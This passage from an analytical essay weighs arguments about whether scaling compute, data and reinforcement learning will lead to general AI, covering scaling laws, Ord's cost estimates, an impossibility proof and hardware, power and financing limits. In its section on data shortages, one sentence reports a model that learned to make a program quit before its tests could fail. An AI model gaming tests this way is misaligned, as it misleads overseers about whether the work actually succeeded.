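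The essay gives good reason to distrust claims that machines need some particular kind of built-in human knowledge, but it is weaker evidence that today's language models will reach general intelligence. Sutton chose his examples after the winners were known, and the lesson can't be used to predict when the next good general method will appear. He also isn't convinced that language models are an example of the lesson. In a September 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he objected that they learn by imitating human-written text, and he expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them.

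### From compute to loss

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI gave the optimists more precise evidence. They trained language models of many sizes and measured the loss, the prediction error described earlier, averaged over all tokens. The loss fell smoothly as they increased the parameters, data or compute, and some trends held across more than seven orders of magnitude. The researchers advised developers to spend most of any extra compute on bigger models. Ten times the compute called for about 5.5 times the parameters but only 1.8 times the data.

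Two years later, DeepMind researchers corrected this advice in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann et al., 2022). They trained more than 400 models and found that parameters and data should grow at the same rate. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Kaplan's team had extrapolated from the early stages of training, which made large models with little data look better than they were. The new rule of thumb was about 20 tokens per parameter, while GPT-3 had fewer than two.

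Hoffmann and colleagues also fitted a formula for the loss:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^*α* + *B*/*D*^*β*

- *L* is the predicted loss per token.
- *E* is the loss that would remain even for a perfect model, because nobody can fully predict what people will write.
- *N* is the number of parameters, and *A*/*N*^*α* is the extra loss from having a limited number of them.
- *D* is the number of training tokens, and *B*/*D*^*β* is the extra loss from having limited data.
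- *A* and *B* set the size of these two extra losses, while *α* and *β* set how quickly they shrink.

The published constants are *E* = 1.69, *A* = 406.4, *B* = 410.7, *α* = 0.34 and *β* = 0.28. The team's own model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so its predicted loss is 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about 1.94. Using ten times the parameters and ten times the data divides the second term by 10^0.34, or about 2.2, and the third by 10^0.28, or about 1.9. The predicted loss falls to 1.69 + 0.038 + 0.086, or about 1.81. Since compute is roughly six times *N* times *D*, this improvement takes 100 times the compute.

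The constants were slightly wrong. Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, partly reconstructed the data, fitted the formula again and got *E* = 1.8172, *A* = 482.01, *B* = 2085.43, *α* = 0.3478 and *β* = 0.3658. They also noticed that the original margins of error were far too narrow, since such precision would have required over 600,000 experiments.

| Parameters | Tokens | Compute, relative to Chinchilla | Loss, published constants | Loss, corrected constants |
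|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1 | 1.937 | 1.974 |
| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 100 | 1.814 | 1.886 |
| 7 trillion | 140 trillion | 10,000 | 1.752 | 1.848 |
| No limit | No limit | No limit | 1.690 | 1.817 |

The correction makes the benefit of scaling look smaller. A hundredfold increase in compute now lowers the predicted loss by 0.09 instead of 0.12. The old prediction for the larger model, 1.814, is lower than the new estimate for a perfect model.

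The corrected formula also fits the 20-token rule better. With the published constants, 1 per cent more data would have helped Chinchilla about 1.6 times as much as 1 per cent more parameters, so Chinchilla should have been smaller. With the corrected constants, the two help almost equally, as they should if the team divided its compute well. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that the main results also hold under different ways of counting parameters. But *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that when small models are used to predict the losses of larger ones, the formula's errors grow as the gap in compute widens.

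### How much is a small fall in loss worth?

The table supports the doubters' complaint about shrinking returns. With the published constants, each hundredfold increase in compute only halves the remaining distance to the best possible loss. Kaplan's simpler formula also shows shrinking returns. The philosopher Toby Ord points out in Tremlett and Ord's *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (2026) that its exponent for compute is about −0.05, so halving the loss takes 20 doublings of compute, or about a million times as much.

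But the loss is an average per token, so small differences add up over many tokens. With the published constants, the larger model in the example would give an ordinary 100-token passage more than 200,000 times the probability that Chinchilla gives it. Small differences in loss can also come with noticeable differences in ability. DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had 280 billion parameters but trained on only 300 billion tokens. The formula predicts a loss of 1.99 for Gopher, only 0.06 above Chinchilla's, and the two used about the same compute. Yet on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, Gopher scored 60 per cent and Chinchilla scored 67.5 per cent.

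The law doesn't predict which abilities a given fall in loss will bring, because most tokens have little to do with any particular ability. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, gives the example of a detective novel that ends by naming the culprit. To predict that name, a model has to follow the plot. Suppose a better model gives the name a probability of 90 per cent instead of 1 per cent. The loss on that token falls by 4.5, but the average over a novel of 100,000 tokens falls by only 0.000045. A model could therefore become much better at following plots while its loss hardly changed, or lower its loss by learning more about punctuation.

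Abilities are even harder to predict on tasks with many steps. If a model gets each step right 90 per cent of the time, it completes a twenty-step task without a mistake about 12 per cent of the time. At 99 per cent per step, it succeeds about 82 per cent of the time. Steady improvement on individual steps can therefore look like a sudden new ability.

OpenAI's work on GPT-4 in 2023 shows both the strength and the limits of extrapolating from smaller models. The company accurately predicted GPT-4's loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute, and it also predicted the success rate on some programming problems. But larger models had been getting worse at a test of whether they judge a past bet by its odds rather than its outcome, and GPT-4 reversed that trend by doing very well.

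### The wall and the late-2024 slowdown

In his March 2022 article "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall", Marcus argued that scaling laws were observations, like Moore's law, and might stop holding. He also objected that they measured how well a model predicts words, while the field needed comprehension and reliability. GPT-4 weakened his case a year later, since it was much better than its predecessors at almost everything researchers tested. His complaint about reliability has held up better, because later models still state false things confidently.

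The argument returned in November 2024, this time with support from inside the industry. The Information reported that OpenAI's next model, code-named Orion, had improved less over GPT-4 than GPT-4 had over GPT-3. Bloomberg reported similar disappointments at Google and Anthropic. Sutskever, who had left OpenAI, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pretraining had levelled off. Altman answered on social media that "there is no wall".

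At a conference that December, Sutskever said that pretraining as people knew it would end. He argued that computing power was still growing, but the world had only one internet, so the field had reached "peak data". In Hoffmann's formula, if the number of parameters *N* keeps growing while the amount of data *D* stays fixed, the loss levels off at *E* + *B*/*D*^*β*. This argument is stronger than the claim that the scaling law had failed, because the law itself implies that more parameters can't make up for a lack of data indefinitely, although better use of the same text can put off the limit.

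OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025. According to Ord, it used about ten times as much pretraining compute as GPT-4, and OpenAI initially charged 15 to 30 times as much for it as for GPT-4o. In OpenAI's own tests, it correctly answered 62.5 per cent of a set of short factual questions, compared with 38.2 per cent for GPT-4o. On the AIME, a mathematics competition for American school students, it scored 36.7 per cent and GPT-4o scored 9.3 per cent, but o3-mini, a much cheaper reasoning model, scored 87.3 per cent.

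So pretraining still worked. GPT-4.5 knew more and reasoned better than GPT-4o, but OpenAI had found a far cheaper way to improve at mathematics and programming. The comparison with earlier generations was also somewhat unfair, because each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 had used about 100 times as much pretraining compute as the one before, while the step to GPT-4.5 used about ten times as much.

### Did reasoning models prove the doubters right?

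A cheaper way to improve models was reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. In September 2024 OpenAI presented o1, its first reasoning model. It scored 74 per cent on the AIME with one attempt per question, while GPT-4o scored 12 per cent. Its performance improved with more reinforcement learning and also with more inference compute, the computation a model uses while answering.

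The doubters were right that pretraining on more text would not be enough by itself. The companies conceded this when they moved a growing share of their effort to a different kind of training. Anyone who had expected to calculate from pretraining budgets when AGI would arrive also needed a different approach, because the most important advance of 2024 came from a change of method that the scaling laws hadn't predicted.

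But most doubters had expected a different kind of solution. Marcus wanted to combine networks with explicit symbols and rules, and LeCun wanted a new design built around a world model. Reasoning models are still the same kind of network, with further training and more computing time for each answer. They also fit Sutton's essay well, since they learn by trial and error and then use the extra computing time to search for an answer. In the years after the reported slowdown, models kept improving on broad measures such as the Epoch Capabilities Index.

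Pretraining may also have had more room to improve than Sutskever suggested. When Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025, Oriol Vinyals, one of the project's leaders, said that better pretraining had contributed to a drastic jump in performance and that there were "no walls in sight". Google has an interest in saying so, and it did not publish how much compute it used.

On balance, the turn to reasoning models weakens the forecast of a general halt more than it weakens the optimists' case, but it makes the progress optimists expect harder to predict. Progress continued because researchers found another method in time, and their success in 2024 doesn't guarantee that they will do so again.

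### Ord on the price of reinforcement learning

Ord, in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025), argued that the new method would soon become too expensive to scale much further. His main evidence was a pair of charts that OpenAI published with o1. One showed its AIME scores rising with reinforcement learning compute, and the other showed them rising with inference compute. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the horizontal axes, but the tick marks showed that each chart covered about a hundredfold increase in compute.

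Ord's argument has four steps:

1. A hundredfold increase in inference compute raised the score from about 20 to 80 per cent. The same increase in reinforcement learning compute raised it only from about 33 to 66 per cent.
2. The second slope is about half the first, so reinforcement learning needs twice as many factors of ten for the same gain. Going from 20 to 80 per cent would take four of them instead of two, or 10,000 times the compute.
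3. Other researchers had estimated that it takes 1,000 times the inference compute to match the benefit of 100 times the pretraining compute, which is one GPT generation.
4. If reinforcement learning needs twice as many factors of ten as inference, matching a GPT generation takes six of them instead of three. That is a millionfold increase.

He found some support in later models. OpenAI trained o3 with about ten times as much reinforcement learning as o1, and o1 could match o3's performance by generating about three times as many tokens.

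Part of the explanation is that a model learns little from each attempt. In pretraining, it gets a correction from every token, whereas in the simplest form of reinforcement learning it might write 10,000 tokens and then learn only whether its final answer was right. In another essay, *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, Ord estimates that this difference reduces the information available per hour of training by a factor of between 1,000 and a million. Still, a little information about how to solve a hard problem may be more useful than a lot of information about which word comes next, and Ord accepts that reinforcement learning can take systems past human level in ways that imitation doesn't.

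Ord argues that reinforcement learning worked so well despite its inefficiency because spending on it started from almost nothing. Suppose that pretraining a model costs 100 units and reinforcement learning costs 1. Ten times as much reinforcement learning raises the total from 101 to only 110. But once reinforcement learning also costs 100 units, another tenfold increase raises the total from 200 to 1,100, or 5.5 times. In July 2025 xAI indicated that it had spent as much on reinforcement learning as on pretraining for its model Grok 4. Ord thought OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were not far behind, and that one further tenfold increase would end cheap scaling.

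That leaves inference compute, which a company pays for every time someone uses the model. Ord (2025) notes in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* that much depends on whether companies use it to serve customers or to train their own models. The second use matters more for an intelligence explosion. A laboratory could let a model think about research problems for a very long time and then train a successor on the best results, paying for the long thinking only once.

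In February 2026 Ord expected "a bit of slowdown" that year and "appreciable slowing in 2027+". He thought compute scaling would contribute about half as much to progress as it had since 2020. He did not predict that progress would stop, and he allowed that a new kind of scaling might replace the old ones. Since his forecast mainly concerns 2027 and later, rapid progress during 2026 doesn't refute it. He also warned that scores on benchmarks that ignore cost might keep rising even as better results become unaffordable, so a fair test of his forecast has to include prices as well as scores.

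### The replies to Ord

In *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, agrees with Ord that reinforcement learning helps largely by letting models make use of longer answers, but does not agree that high costs will last. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. GPT-5.2's tokens were more expensive, but the total cost still fell by a factor of about three in eight months, equivalent to a factor of about five in a year.

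Epoch AI estimates very roughly that the cost of a given level of ability falls by five to ten times a year. At the faster rate, a task that costs $50,000 today would cost $500 in two years. But smaller models trained to imitate larger ones tend to do better on benchmarks than in other work, so the real decline may be slower. Falling prices help most with abilities that already exist. The next level of ability may still be unaffordable when it first arrives, though falling prices would let a laboratory run many more copies of a model soon afterwards.

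The other part of the reply is about the evidence for Ord's 10,000-fold figure. He had to read slopes from a few points on charts with missing numbers, and better algorithms can change the slope. Epoch AI cites an experiment in which one reinforcement learning method had more than twice the slope of another, though at a much smaller scale. Doubling the slope would halve the number of factors of ten in Ord's estimates, so his 10,000 would become 100 and his million would become 1,000.

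Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2026), studied this more systematically, using over 400,000 hours of graphics processor time. They found that performance followed an S-curve as compute increased. Some methods levelled off at a higher score than others, while many smaller design choices affected only how quickly a model approached its ceiling. This supports both sides to some extent. Developers can get more from compute by improving their methods, but for a fixed method and set of problems, adding compute eventually stops improving performance.

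Ord makes a related argument about agents, models that carry out tasks over many steps. METR, which tests AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. These horizons have grown exponentially, but in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* Ord suspected that the cost of each hour of work was growing too. If so, agents might become able to do a month's work without being cheaper than a person.

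Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, came to the opposite conclusion on the same question. It compared the cost of using a model with that of paying a person for the same task, and found that this ratio, measured at each model's time horizon, had not increased from one model to the next. When it counted only tasks on which the AI cost at most one thirty-second as much as a person, the horizon still doubled about every three months. In another post, *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, it explained why the total cost is misleading. A person also charges more for a week's work than for an hour's, so a model that uses more tokens on a longer task isn't necessarily less efficient. This convincingly answers the worry about agents' costs so far, but it doesn't show how much the next increase in training compute will improve models.

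*Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series*, a post on the forum LessWrong, adds that effective compute would grow even if spending stopped rising. If better algorithms multiply it by 3 each year and better hardware by 1.4, it grows by a factor of 4.2 a year, or tenfold every 1.6 years. At that rate, the hundredfold increase that makes up one GPT generation would take about three years. The estimate assumes that algorithms would keep improving at the same rate, though researchers find many of those improvements by running ever larger experiments.

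Ord's case for slower progress is therefore plausible but far from secure. His point that reinforcement learning started from a low level is simple accounting and doesn't depend on the charts. But his millionfold estimate relies on them and multiplies several rough comparisons together, so it could easily be wrong by a factor of a thousand.

### A claimed proof that learning can't work

Iris van Rooij, Olivia Guest and other cognitive scientists and computer scientists made a much stronger claim than Ord's. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), they said they had proved that nobody can feasibly create human-like AI by learning from data. By their account, any system built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy" that resembles human thought in easy tests.

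They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who has perfect data. She can collect as many examples as she likes of situations and what people do in them, and can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. She has to find a program, within a fixed length limit, that chooses human-like behaviour. Her method only has to succeed with a probability that isn't negligible, and the program only has to do slightly better than chance.

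The theorem says that her problem is intractable, which means that the resources needed grow so fast with the complexity of the situations that no computer could keep up. The proof uses another problem, called Perfect-vs-Chance. It supplies strings of 0s and 1s, each with a label of 0 or 1, and guarantees that one of two things is true. Either a short, fast program predicts every label, or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The task is to find out which. An earlier result by Shuichi Hirahara implies that this is intractable, given standard assumptions in computer science. The proof then runs:

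1. Suppose that Dr Ingenia has a fast method that solves her problem.
2. Give it the strings and labels from Perfect-vs-Chance, as if they were situations and human behaviour.
3. Test the program it produces on new examples. Repeat this several times and keep the best program.
4. If the best program does clearly better than chance, a perfect program must exist. If not, there is probably none.

This would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which is impossible under the same assumptions, so Dr Ingenia can't have such a method.

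Michael Guerzhoy, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, argues in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024) that the second step is wrong. A method that learns human behaviour need not work on arbitrary strings, because human behaviour has a great deal of structure. Chess players follow the rules of chess, for example, and people rarely write random letters. The proof he criticises covers any data that a computer could generate efficiently, including data designed to be unlearnable, such as the output of a cryptographic code. It therefore shows that no method can learn everything, which researchers already knew.

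Guerzhoy tests the proof by replacing human behaviour with the labels of the ImageNet photographs. The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would also show that learning to label those photographs is infeasible, yet neural networks do it well. The proof would even rule out learning to tell bright pictures from dark ones.

This objection seems decisive against the published proof. Language models are also hard to reconcile with the practical conclusions that van Rooij and colleagues draw. Writing is a form of human behaviour, and Chinchilla predicted it by choosing among about 32,000 possible tokens. Random guessing would give the right token a probability of 0.003 per cent, while a loss of 1.94 corresponds to a typical probability of about 14 per cent. No single success can refute a theorem about how difficulty grows with complexity. But doing even slightly better than chance was supposed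 to be out of reach in situations of realistic complexity, and models do several thousand times better than chance on ordinary text.

Someone might still repair the proof, but they would need a mathematical description of human behaviour precise enough to prove things about, and Guerzhoy notes that nobody has one. They would also have to show that no learning method suits that kind of data the way some network designs suit photographs. Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have shown that people can build AGI by learning from data, and van Rooij and colleagues are right that nobody has proved AGI to be inevitable.

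A later paper, *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026), adds an argument from evolution. If the physical world produced people, anyone who thinks that no physical process can feasibly produce human-level language has to believe that something extraordinarily unlikely happened on Earth. This argument is stronger against claims that machines can't reach human-level language than against claims that they won't reach it soon, since evolution had billions of years and a whole planet.

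Guerzhoy also tried to restate other well-known objections to language models in computer science terms. Surprisingly many, including LeCun's argument about world models, amounted to much the same claim, that a large enough network could represent what it needs to know but can't learn it from a feasible amount of data. Mathematics alone is unlikely to settle whether this is true, because the answer depends on how much data there is and how efficiently future methods will use it.

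## 2022 to 2026: data, chips, electricity and money as limits

Larger training runs need more data, chips, electricity and money, and any of these could run short. According to Epoch AI, the compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. A person can accept the optimists' claims about what scaling achieves and still doubt that it can continue for long.

Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, a study from 2024, forecast that a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would be feasible by the end of the decade. That is 10,000 times the estimated compute of GPT-4, and GPT-4 exceeded GPT-2 by a similar factor. The researchers estimated the largest run that each input would allow by 2030:

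| Limit | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Electricity at a single site (1 to 5 gigawatts) | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Electricity across many American sites (2 to 45 gigawatts) | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Delays within the calculation | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

The delays arise because a network's layers run one after another, and each training step has to wait for the previous one. Past a certain point, extra chips don't shorten the wait. The study forecast that electricity would run short first and chips second. It did not predict whether companies would be willing to pay.

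The largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Reaching 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would take a 400-fold increase. If training compute grows fivefold each year, that would take about 3.7 years (log 400 / log 5), until spring 2029.

By November 2026 the same trend implies a training run of about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Nobody has reported one that large, but companies now disclose little about training, so the hardware is better evidence. Computing power is usually measured in Nvidia H100 chips, each of which performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second. A million H100s running at 40 per cent of full speed for 100 days would perform 3.5 × 10²⁷ operations, and the largest sites of late 2026 have roughly that many H100-equivalents. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If that continues, one site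 could complete a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 100 days by early 2030. The forecast is therefore roughly on schedule, although the largest site planned for the start of 2028 would have 3.7 million H100-equivalents, fewer than the roughly 5 million needed to stay on trend.

### Running out of text

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, estimated how much public text people have written and when developers will have used it all. The 2024 revision of their paper reasons as follows:

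1. Google's index has about 250 billion web pages, with about 7,000 bytes of plain text each, and a token takes up about 4 bytes. Allowing for the uncertainty in these numbers, the total is about 510 trillion tokens, with a range of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.
2. Developers can train on 10 to 40 per cent of this without making their models much worse.
3. Training on the same text repeatedly can be worth up to five times as much text. Together, these adjustments give an effective stock of about 400 trillion tokens.
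4. The largest training sets of 2024 had about 10 trillion tokens, and training sets had been growing 2.4-fold a year. A fortyfold increase at that rate takes 4.2 years.

The revised estimate is that text will run out between 2026 and 2032, with 2028 as the central date. The original estimate for high-quality text was before 2026. Experiments then showed that carefully filtered web pages can be as useful as hand-picked sources, so more text counted as usable.

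Under the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, training on 400 trillion tokens takes about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need about 800 trillion tokens, twice the effective stock of text. Images and video could add the equivalent of roughly 1,650 trillion tokens, but it is unclear how much a language model learns from a token of video.

Models can also write new training text, known as synthetic data. In a 2024 experiment, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, then trained each new model on the previous one's output. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church towers produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Rare words and facts disappear first because each model produces them less often than they appeared in its training text, so they may not appear in the next model's training text at all.

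Developers can keep the original text, though. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) did so, adding each generation's output to it, and their models did not collapse. In a simple mathematical version, replacing the data adds the same error every generation, so the total grows without limit. When the data accumulate, generation *n* adds only 1/*n*² as much error, so the total never exceeds 1.65 times the first generation's error.

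A model trained on synthetic text may avoid collapse without learning anything new. Microsoft's Phi-4, a small model from December 2024, got about 40 per cent of its training tokens from synthetic text, much of which GPT-4o had written. It scored 56 per cent on a set of graduate-level science questions, ahead of GPT-4o's 51. But on short factual questions it scored 3 per cent, while GPT-4o scored 39. Phi-4's size explains part of this gap, since a small network can store fewer facts. Synthetic text can spell out reasoning that human writers leave out, which seems to help a lot, but it is a poor source of facts that the model generating it lacks.

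Training environments, which are collections of tasks with automatic checks, are a better answer to the data shortage. A model practises on the tasks through reinforcement learning. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in January 2025 that its model R1-Zero had improved this way from 15.6 to 71 per cent on the AIME, a mathematics exam, without studying human solutions. The checks provide new information, so developers can get more of it by adding tasks.

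Researchers dispute how much new ability reinforcement learning creates. Yang Yue and colleagues (2025) gave models hundreds of attempts at each problem and found that the versions without reinforcement learning solved at least as many problems as the versions with it. In those experiments, the training had mostly made existing abilities more reliable. The automatic checks used in training can also be faulty. In March 2025 OpenAI described a model that had learned during training to make a program quit before its tests could fail. A shortage of text seems unlikely to stop progress soon, but it may concentrate progress in subjects where a computer can check the answer.

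### Faster processors, slower memory

Manufacturers are still shrinking transistors, but with more difficulty. Leaking current, which ended the rise in clock speeds, is still a problem, and different parts of a chip no longer shrink at the same rate. The memory cells built into processors hardly shrank between the 5- and 3-nanometre generations. The "3-nanometre" label is a product name, and neighbouring transistor gates in that generation are more than 40 nanometres apart.

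Designers have partly made up for this by using shorter numbers. An H100 performs twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. Newer chips also work with 4-bit numbers, but designers can halve the length only a few more times. Even so, Epoch AI's Venkat Somala estimates that AI chips' performance per dollar has risen by about 49 per cent a year since 2023.

Memory has improved more slowly than processors. Amir Gholami and colleagues (2024) found that over two decades, the peak speed of processors had tripled every two years, while the rate at which memory delivers data had grown only 1.6-fold every two years. At those rates, the gap widens by a factor of more than 500 in twenty years.

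To produce one token for a single user, a chip has to read all of an ordinary language model's parameters from memory. At 16 bits, each parameter takes up two bytes and requires two operations, or one operation per byte. An H100 can perform about 300 operations in the time it takes to fetch a byte, so it would be idle more than 99 per cent of the time. Companies avoid most of this waste by serving many users at once, so that one reading of the parameters produces a token for each of them. But each user's conversation also takes up memory, which limits how many users can share a chip.

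Manufacturers of AI chips place high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory chips, right beside the processor. Joining the two, a step called advanced packaging, takes special equipment and was the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) describes how the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC then expanded its packaging lines, and memory became the bottleneck instead. By the end of 2025, HBM made up about two thirds of the cost of an AI chip's components. Processors could be the next bottleneck, because the four big American designers of AI chips are using a growing share of the world's most advanced processor wafers. That share was only about 11 per cent in 2024 and 2025, so they could outbid phone makers for more.

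HBM is a form of DRAM, the working memory in computers and phones, and it competes with ordinary DRAM for the same wafers (Engadget, *There is no end in sight for the GPU supply problem*). In the third quarter of 2026, worldwide DRAM revenue was 369 per cent higher than a year earlier, but shipments had risen only about 4 per cent, according to the market analysts Counterpoint (cited in TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets as demand for AI data centers drives 369% year-over-year*). The average price must therefore have been about 4.5 times as high as a year earlier.

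More money can't produce much more memory before new factories open in 2028. Hindustan Times' *The Mad Dash For Memory Chips* reports that DRAM capacity should grow by 50 per cent between 2026 and 2028. SK Hynix, one of the three main makers, has sold its output through 2029. A Samsung executive expected the share of DRAM production that is high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to rise from 20 per cent in 2026 to almost 30 per cent in 2027. If that share reached 35 per cent in 2028, HBM output would grow about 2.6-fold in two years, or 1.6-fold a year.

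The computing power of newly sold AI chips has been growing much faster than that, at about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023, according to Epoch AI. This growth will probably slow before 2028 unless designers find ways to use less memory per operation. The shortage may not last, since memory makers have often built too many factories after a boom. Howell (2026) discusses the risk that they will do so again in *Beyond the Memory Cycle*.

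### Power for one enormous site

As of November 2026, the largest AI data centre was the one Amazon built for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts the capacity of its computing equipment at 1,037 megawatts (MW). Colossus 2, which belongs to SpaceX's AI business, has 946 MW. The city of San Diego draws about 800 MW on average.

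If a site like Colossus 2 doubled its power every year, it would need 1,892 MW after one year and about 15 gigawatts (GW) after four, in late 2030. But the record for site power has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, and at that rate the site would need 26 GW by late 2030. An earlier Epoch AI projection also assumed yearly doubling but gave only 9 GW for 2030 because it started from the much smaller sites of 2025.

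The United States generated 477 GW on average in 2023, so 15 GW would be about 3 per cent of its supply. Delivering that much to one place would be harder, because the country's largest power station, the Grand Coulee Dam, has a capacity of 6.8 GW. But a company could divide a training run among several sites. Epoch AI also estimated in 2024 that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need only about 6 GW, assuming that chips became more efficient and runs lasted longer.

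Grid connections are slow. A typical American power plant completed in 2023 had taken nearly five years to go from connection request to operation, according to researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. A data centre can take less than two years to build, so some companies don't wait for the grid. Epoch AI's *AI Supercomputers* notes that xAI ran the first Colossus on mobile generators because the local grid couldn't supply enough power. Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) counts more than 350 announced projects of over 100 MW, the largest of which would have their own off-grid power supply. Many of these projects may never open. The International Energy Agency, which allowed for some delays, projected in April 2025 that data centres of all kinds would use about 945 terawatt-hours in 2030, more than twice their 2024 consumption but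 only about 3 per cent of the world's electricity.

Electricity has so far held AI companies back less than many people expected, because the companies were willing to pay for generators. Electricity costs much less than the chips it powers, so a company with idle chips has a strong reason to buy it even at a high price. Paying more works less well at a scale of 15 GW, where makers of turbines and transformers also have to expand.

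### Spending that outgrows cash flow

Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft spent more than $210 billion on buildings and equipment in the third quarter of 2026, 84 per cent more than a year earlier. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts their combined plans for the full year at between $720 billion and $740 billion. Microsoft lowered its plan by $5 billion in October, blaming late deliveries of capacity from other companies.

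A rough calculation shows how much revenue this spending requires. If $730 billion of equipment lasts five years, it costs $146 billion a year. In 2024 David Cahn of the investment firm Sequoia Capital assumed that revenue has to be twice the cost of a data centre, to cover the other expenses and profits of the companies that use it. On that basis, one year's spending requires about $290 billion of revenue a year. If the companies spent the same amount every year, they would need nearly $1.5 trillion a year by the fifth year, about three times Alphabet's present total revenue. Some of the spending has nothing to do with AI and buildings last longer than chips, which makes the estimate too high, but it would be too low if spending keeps rising.

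Demand is growing very quickly. Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL Stock Slumps 11% After-Hours* reports that Google's cloud division took in $30.7 billion in the third quarter, 103 per cent more than a year earlier, and made an operating profit of $11.1 billion. But Alphabet as a whole spent $9.1 billion more than its operations brought in. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* cites a Bank of America estimate that the big data-centre companies could spend up to $1,163 billion in 2027, about $163 billion more than their operations would bring in.

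They can borrow the difference for a while. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026. In an August newsletter, Epoch AI's Campbell Hutcheson used Anthropic's expansion to argue that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. That seems right for 2027, but borrowing makes spending in later years depend more on investors' confidence.

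### Why growth might slow around 2030

If each dollar buys 49 per cent more performance every year, spending on the largest training runs has to rise about 3.4-fold a year for their compute to grow fivefold a year, unless the runs also get longer. Total spending has grown much more slowly than that, and even its present growth of 84 per cent a year can't last. At that rate, $730 billion in 2026 would become $8.4 trillion in 2030, about a quarter of the American economy today.

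Training compute has been able to grow faster than the supply of chips because developers use a growing share of the chips. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used just 20 to 30 per cent of the world's AI computing power in 2025. But if training grows fivefold a year and the chip supply 2.5-fold, the share that training needs doubles every year, and would rise from a quarter of the world's chips to all of them in two years.

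The table shows when a run would reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP at different rates of growth, starting from Grok 4 in July 2025.

| Growth per year | Assumption | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 5 times | The trend since 2020 continues | Spring 2029 |
| 2.5 times | Training grows only as fast as recent chip sales | Early 2032 |
| 1.49 times | Spending stops rising and chips keep improving | Mid-2040 |

The doubters are right that growth in training compute has to slow, because spending can't keep multiplying. Ord expects the slowdown to begin as early as 2027. The date is less certain, because it depends on revenue. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* argues that growth will probably last until 2030, but lists investor sentiment and shortages of chips or energy among the most credible reasons it might not. Compute would still grow after a slowdown. A hundredfold increase would take about eleven and a half years at the lowest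 rate in the table, compared with just under three at the highest.

People who think AGI may be close use the same arithmetic. Benjamin Todd of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours argued in 2025 that either AI would become transformative by around 2030 or its progress would slow greatly. On this view, a limit on spending makes the next few years unusually important, and each later year without AGI should make people expect a longer wait.

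### How much can better algorithms replace?

Researchers also keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute, and this could continue after spending levels off. Anson Ho and colleagues (2024) compared language models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that the compute needed to reach a given loss had halved about every eight months, an efficiency gain of nearly 3 times a year. In January 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed that the gain was about 4 times a year. In December 2025 Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute estimated about 60 times a year, though he warned that his quick analysis might contain major mistakes.

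These estimates differ so much partly because they measure different things. Ho's team measured how well models predict text, while Scher used benchmark scores. Reinforcement learning on mathematics can greatly raise a model's benchmark score without making it better at predicting ordinary text. Benchmark scores can also exaggerate progress if developers train on similar questions.

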